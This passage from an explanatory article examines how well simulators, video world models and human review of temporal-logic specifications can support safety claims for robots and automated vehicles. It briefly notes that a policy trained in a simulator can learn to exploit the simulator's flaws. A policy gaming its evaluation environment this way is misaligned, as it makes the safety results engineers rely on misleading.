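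An error of this size limits what any number of simulated trials can show. A million trials can measure the failure rate in the simulator very precisely, but if that rate may differ from the real one by 7 percentage points, they can't show that the real robot fails less than 1 per cent of the time.

### Predicting safety is harder than predicting success

*MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines safety separately from success. Its benchmark contains household tasks with rules in temporal logic, and a monitor checks every simulated attempt against the rules. Policies trained for the tasks broke a rule in 6 to 21 per cent of their successful attempts, for example by knocking over an object before opening a drawer.

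They then compared three policies in four matched settings, with each policy making 30 attempts per setting in simulation and 30 on a real robot arm. Across the 12 combinations of policy and setting, the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for success and 0.88 for success without a violation. It was 0.09 for the rate of violations, which is practically no relationship. The same unsafe behaviour appeared in simulation and on the real arm, but not equally often.

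Some of this may be noise. If the true violation rate is 10 per cent, the rate measured over 30 attempts is typically off by about 5 percentage points, which could hide a real relationship. The simulated scenes also matched the real ones only approximately, and a person judged the real attempts while software judged the simulated ones. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a good match on success as evidence about safety.

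The correlation can also be lower when tasks require precision. *X2Real* (2026) reports 0.96 for general handling tasks but 0.84 when precise tasks are included. In one task, a policy trained on real data had to put a pair of glasses on a shelf. When the policy fumbled in the simulator, the legs of the glasses could fold, and it couldn't recover because its training data didn't include that situation.

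All these figures depend on which policies the researchers chose. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that r becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates, and that only paired trials, not realistic images, can show whether a simulator is useful. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give wrong results for a policy that enters new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A policy trained inside a simulator can learn to exploit such flaws during training.

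### Driving in generated video

Companies are building similar models for cars. Waymo uses one, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, to create situations that its cars rarely encounter. The British company Wayve lists testing among the uses of its GAIA-3. OmniDreams works inside NVIDIA's driving simulator, AlpaSim. It generates the car's sensor data, while the simulator handles traffic and physics.

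AlpaSim's separation of vehicle physics from image generation helps with validation. If ordinary equations determine how the car brakes, engineers can inspect them and compare their results with track tests. For the generated images, they then need to check only whether the car's perception software reacts as it would to a real street. The correlations above can't be used to establish this, because they all come from robots that handle objects.

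### Realistic video and physical laws

A generated video can look right and still be physically wrong. *Principia* (2026) tested six video generators for consistency with physical relationships. All six scored around 0.8 out of 1 on a standard test of visual quality but below 0.5 on physics. The physics scores overstate how well the generators follow physics, because the researchers first removed videos with obviously wrong motion, such as a dropped object that didn't fall.

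*PhysicsMind* (2026) found large errors in seven generators on tasks involving the centre of mass. The generators did better on Newton's first law, under which an object keeps moving in a straight line unless a force acts on it, but some objects still turned back partway.

The tests also have faults. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited a benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments, and revised 57.6 per cent of its samples. The revisions changed the ranking of six models, reversing the order of roughly a quarter of the pairs. These benchmarks also test general video generators, which may do worse than a model trained on thousands of hours of one robot's movements.

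Better training may well correct these errors, but even a perfectly accurate video model would not be an analytic formula like v²/2a. It would give one outcome for each starting scene and series of commands, so engineers couldn't read off the worst case or show that nothing unusual happens between two speeds they have tried. It would be only at Level 1 in the ranking of world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, because nobody can inspect how it works.

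*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) describes a related problem. A model may learn from recordings that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers need to know what would happen to a particular car if visibility dropped, and the recordings may not show this. If drivers usually slow down in fog, for instance, the recordings contain little evidence about a car that doesn't. Zou adds that such models rarely come with a statement of their assumptions or the limits within which they apply, and a safety argument needs both.

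Engineers can use conformal prediction to bound most of a model's errors without understanding the network. For example, they could compare a video model's predicted stopping distances with real stops and add a margin that covers 99 per cent of the errors. They could then use this bound in a safety argument, but only for conditions like those of the recorded stops.

### What regulators ask of a simulation

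Under European Union rules from 2022, manufacturers seeking approval for a fully automated vehicle can use simulation as evidence if they show that it is credible. They have to document what their simulation tools can do, how accurately the tools reproduce physical tests, whether the software and data are sound, what training users need, and whether the tools suit the vehicle's operational design domain. United Nations guidelines on assessing automated driving set out much the same criteria.

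These demands are closer to an audit than to a proof of conformance, but they tie the evidence to a purpose, which a single correlation coefficient does not. By that standard, the simulator in *MANIGUARD* would be credible for choosing the more capable of two robots, but not for estimating how often either knocks something over.

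## Whether people can tell what a formal specification says

Even a credible simulator can only check a robot against the rules someone has given it. In *MANIGUARD* those rules were formulas in temporal logic, and somebody had to decide that they expressed what people mean by handling household objects safely. A better model of the world wouldn't remove this step. With the complete and analytic model Jilk asked for, a computer could derive everything that follows from the shuttle's specification, but a person would still have to confirm that the formula for the requirement matches what the residents want. The flawed following-distance formula failed at this step, although its algebra was correct.

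Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret formal specifications because every symbol has a fixed meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims about temporal logic. None reported a test on anyone except their own authors, so Siu and colleagues ran such a test.

### Judging the rules of a simple game

Their 62 participants included members of the public and researchers from formal-methods groups. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Beside each map was a specification of the plans blue could follow, written in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to temporal logic, like the half-second in the shuttle's rule. Participants chose one of three answers:

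- valid, because every plan that meets the specification wins;
- invalid, because no plan can meet the specification;
- invalid, because some plan meets the specification and loses.

This is a small validation problem in which the requirement is that blue wins. The participants had a complete model of the world, since the map and the rules included everything that could affect the result. They still answered correctly only 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

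Siu and colleagues showed the specifications in three formats: the raw formula, English text with one condition per line and nested conditions indented, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only difficulty. Longer specifications weren't significantly harder either, though even the longest had only 49 symbols.

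Participants usually recognised a valid specification, but they also usually approved one that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop once they find it. Wrongly approving a specification is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because the approved rules permit an accident.

Training in formal methods helped only a little. The correlation between participants' familiarity with formal methods and their scores was 0.28. The 13 people most familiar with the field were very confident in their answers, and about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

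The game was new to all the participants, and they had no software to help them. Practising engineers would know their own system and have more time, but they would face much longer specifications.

Siu's group then tried a standard teaching method, making people work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a second paper called *STL*, gave 55 people ten specifications each for a similar game. Some participants had to draw three winning plans that met a specification before calling it valid, or one losing plan that met it before calling it invalid. For one group, software rejected any plan that broke the specification.

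Overall accuracy was 65 per cent. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 per cent, and the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 45 per cent. People who drew no plans scored 62 per cent, those who drew plans without feedback scored 66, and those who drew plans with feedback scored 67. These differences weren't statistically significant, although drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent.

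When a specification was invalid, participants who wrongly approved it were more likely than those who correctly rejected it to have drawn plans that met it. They apparently understood what the rules allowed but hadn't looked for a plan that loses, and three winning plans don't show that every plan wins. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A model checker similarly searches for a run that breaks a property.

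### Two common mistakes in short formulas

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began their study after a roboticist gave a talk that included a short introduction to linear temporal logic, the version without numbers that uses G, F and U. The introduction contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it. Over two years they asked students and researchers to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. After a first round with 90 students to find good questions, the error rates were:

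| Participants | Errors in reading formulas | Errors in writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students (2022) | 24% | 47% |

Most of the researchers worked in formal methods, and all had used or studied the logic before. Error rates in practice may differ, because nobody had a tool that could test a formula's meaning and the questions concerned coloured lights or a toy-like locomotive. But the formulas were far shorter than a real robot's specification.

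The commonest mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose an engineer writes the shuttle's rule as

near → F≤0.5 ( brake U stopped )

without the G in front. A formula with no G applies only to the first moment of a run. If the street is empty when the shuttle leaves its depot, *near* is false at that moment, so the whole formula is true. The shuttle could then drive at every pedestrian it meets for the rest of the day without violating its specification.

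The commonest mistake in reading concerned "until". Suppose the rule for a blocked road is

wait U clear

The formula requires the road to clear eventually, because U requires its second part to happen at some point, whereas "wait until the road is clear" in everyday English doesn't. If a fallen tree blocks the road for good, a shuttle that waits forever violates the rule. Logicians have a separate, weaker operator for the everyday meaning. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 in the last round confused the two when translating formulas into English. This matters for validation because a reader who misunderstands U won't see why a proof that the shuttle obeys the rule needs a domain assumption. The shuttle doesn't control the road, so the proof has to assume that every blocked road eventually clears.

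### A notation with levels

A different notation may be easier to read. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, split a long formula into levels. Suppose a robot arm has to place a circle first, then a diamond and a star in any order, and finally a heart. An ordinary formula lists every movement and every restriction on the order together. In the hierarchical version, the top line gives only the order of the stages:

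F ( circle ∧ F ( middle ∧ F heart ) )

Separate lines below define each stage, for example *circle* as picking up the circle and later putting it down.

Participants read a formula and chose which of four English descriptions matched it. They were right 65.0 per cent of the time with ordinary formulas and 86.3 per cent with hierarchical ones, and their average time per question fell from 78 to 47 seconds.

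Luo and Liu recruited only 25 people with a background in science or engineering and excluded five for doing badly on these same questions, leaving 80 answers for each notation. If the five had guessed at random on every question, including them would change the scores to about 57 and 74 per cent, so the screening probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The two formulas in each pair were not logically equivalent, so some of the difference may come from their meaning rather than their layout. Choosing a matching description is also easier than predicting whether every permitted plan would succeed, which was the task Siu and colleagues set.

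### How well the usual remedies work

Engineers seldom rely on reading alone. A model checker can return a counterexample, and Dinh and Holvoet used one to discover missing assumptions about their drone. But it does so only when the system violates the formula, so if both are wrong in the same way, as Greenman and colleagues point out, no counterexample appears. A shuttle that checks for pedestrians only in its first moment would satisfy the rule with the missing G.

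A vacuity check tests whether a formula holds for a trivial reason. The software replaces part of the formula, for example everything after the arrow, with "false" and repeats the proof. If the proof still succeeds, that part made no difference. The check would expose the missing G if every run in the model starts on an empty street, because *near* is then false at the first moment, the only one the formula covers without G. If some runs start with a pedestrian in view, the part after the arrow does matter, and the formula passes the check even though it is wrong. None of the experiments described so far gave participants a vacuity check, so they don't show how much one would help.

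Another remedy is to translate the formula back into ordinary language. The text format in the capture-the-flag study did this, with no significant gain in accuracy. A literal translation can also leave a misunderstanding in place, since "wait until clear" reads the same whichever "until" the writer meant. NASA's FRET tool does the reverse, turning sentences in restricted English into temporal logic. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, counts it among the tools that help a formula match its requirement but can't prove that it does.

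Showing people example runs has the best experimental support, provided that software chooses the runs. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) describes PICK, a tool for people who ask a language model for a formula. PICK gathers several candidate formulas, computes runs on which they disagree, and asks the user to accept or reject each run. It drops a candidate after two votes against it.

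Suppose the user wants a red light to be on at exactly one step. With X for "at the next step", two candidates are

F ( red ∧ X G ¬red )

¬red U ( red ∧ X G ¬red )

The first formula requires the light to be on at some step and off from then on, but allows earlier flashes. It looks right, and several of Greenman's researchers wrote something like it. The second formula excludes earlier flashes. A user who sees the run "on, off, on, then off for good" can reject that run without reading either formula.

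Using PICK, 50 people recruited online without screening for knowledge of temporal logic answered three such problems correctly 56 per cent of the time. People with training had scored 43 and 44 per cent on the same problems in two earlier studies. The comparison is biased in PICK's favour, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, whereas PICK's candidates included the right one. The improvement was statistically significant on only one of the three problems.

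For two other formal languages, Prasad and colleagues included control groups that chose directly from the same candidates. In one problem about patterns for calendar dates, none of the candidates was correct. In the control group, 26 per cent recognised this, compared with 66 to 70 per cent of those who judged examples. On some other problems, the gain from judging examples was too small to be significant.

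Prasad and colleagues mention roboticists as possible users of such a tool, but their temporal-logic problems were about coloured lights, and the candidates came from earlier participants' answers, not from a language model. A robot's runs are also harder to judge. If a run shows only the shuttle's signals, the user can see that *near* is false but not whether a pedestrian is standing in the lane.

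### Cheaper proofs, more to read

Proofs used to take so much work that few machines had one, and whoever wrote the proof had usually studied the specification for months. AI systems now write both programs and proofs quickly, and a small checker can confirm the proofs without anyone reading them. Ammann concludes in a 2026 plan for ARIA that trust therefore "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people still have to audit.

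Lahiri (2026) makes the same point about ordinary software in *Intent Formalization*. Programmers can test code against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. In one of Lahiri's examples, a language model wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Similarly, a shuttle that never leaves its depot satisfies G ¬struck.

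Software found that fault by altering correct results and checking whether the specification rejected the altered versions. In all, the evaluation found five mislabelled or inconsistent specifications that human reviewers had missed. An engineer could test the shuttle's rule similarly, by deleting the braking from a recorded stop and checking whether the rule rejects the altered recording. The method requires examples that somebody has already judged correct, and it only tests the kinds of alteration somebody thought to try.

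Programmers also judged code better when they were asked about well-chosen examples. In a study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri describes, a tool showed them tests on which different versions of AI-written code disagreed, and they approved or rejected each test. The share of code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The tasks were small programming exercises whose results a person can check at a glance. A robot's behaviour over several minutes is rarely that easy to check.

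A second AI system can check the first one's specification, but it may make the same mistake. Tan cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even among models from different companies. If one model leaves out the G and another describes the result as "whenever someone is near, the shuttle brakes", the reader will wrongly think the specification contains that rule. Tan concludes that agreement among models doesn't guarantee correctness, and that engineers have to measure how well it predicts correctness before they rely on it. A person's approval of a formal text doesn't prove that the text is faithful to the requirement either, and Tan treats it only as a decision to record.

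Ammann wants tools that bring edge cases and hidden assumptions to an auditor's attention. Hurley and colleagues had proposed finding edge cases with signal temporal logic, which can measure the margin by which a run satisfies a formula, so software could pick out the runs that barely satisfy it. In one such run, the shuttle would start braking 0.49 seconds after a "near" reading, and a simulation could show the residents how close it comes to the pedestrian. Hurley and colleagues did not test whether people who watch such runs approve fewer bad specifications.
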